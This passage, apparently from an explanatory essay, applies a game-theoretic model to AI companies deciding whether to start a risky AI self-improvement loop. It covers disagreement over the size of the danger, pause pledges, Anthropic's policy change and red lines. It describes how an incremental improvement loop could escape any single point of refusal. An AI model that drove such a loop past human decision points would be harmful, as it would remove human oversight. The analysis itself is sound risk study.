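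The game assumes that *r* is known, but nobody understands these systems well enough to estimate it reliably, so two companies may disagree. Suppose one believes *r* is 1/2, the other believes it is 3/2, and the damage is no greater if both start than if only one does. The first company starts regardless of what the second does. The second would have held back on its own, but once the first starts, it expects to lose less by joining in. The more optimistic company can therefore decide for both. This is more likely when companies understand the systems poorly, because they have more room to disagree about the danger.

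The game also helps explain what an unconditional pledge to pause can achieve. If the rival believes the pledge, *q* falls to zero, and a rival that puts *r* above 1 does best by pausing too. A pledge to pause only when ahead is much less reassuring, particularly when the companies are close. But an unconditional pledge does not restrain a rival that thinks the danger is small, and the company that keeps it gives up the benefit while still sharing the damage. Anthropic's change of policy makes sense if it expected its competitors to continue anyway.

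Treating the start as a single decision is a simplification. Conitzer suggests that people might start a dangerous process out of habit, because they got used to pushing ahead when the systems were weaker, much as the tenants might go on lighting candles after the shops began to sell only very large ones. An improvement loop fits this description well, because if it doubles performance through 70 changes worth 1 percent each, no single change stands out as the one to refuse.

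Conitzer notes that people could create a definite decision point by agreeing on a clear red line. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and the company said in its share prospectus that it might soon meet that threshold.
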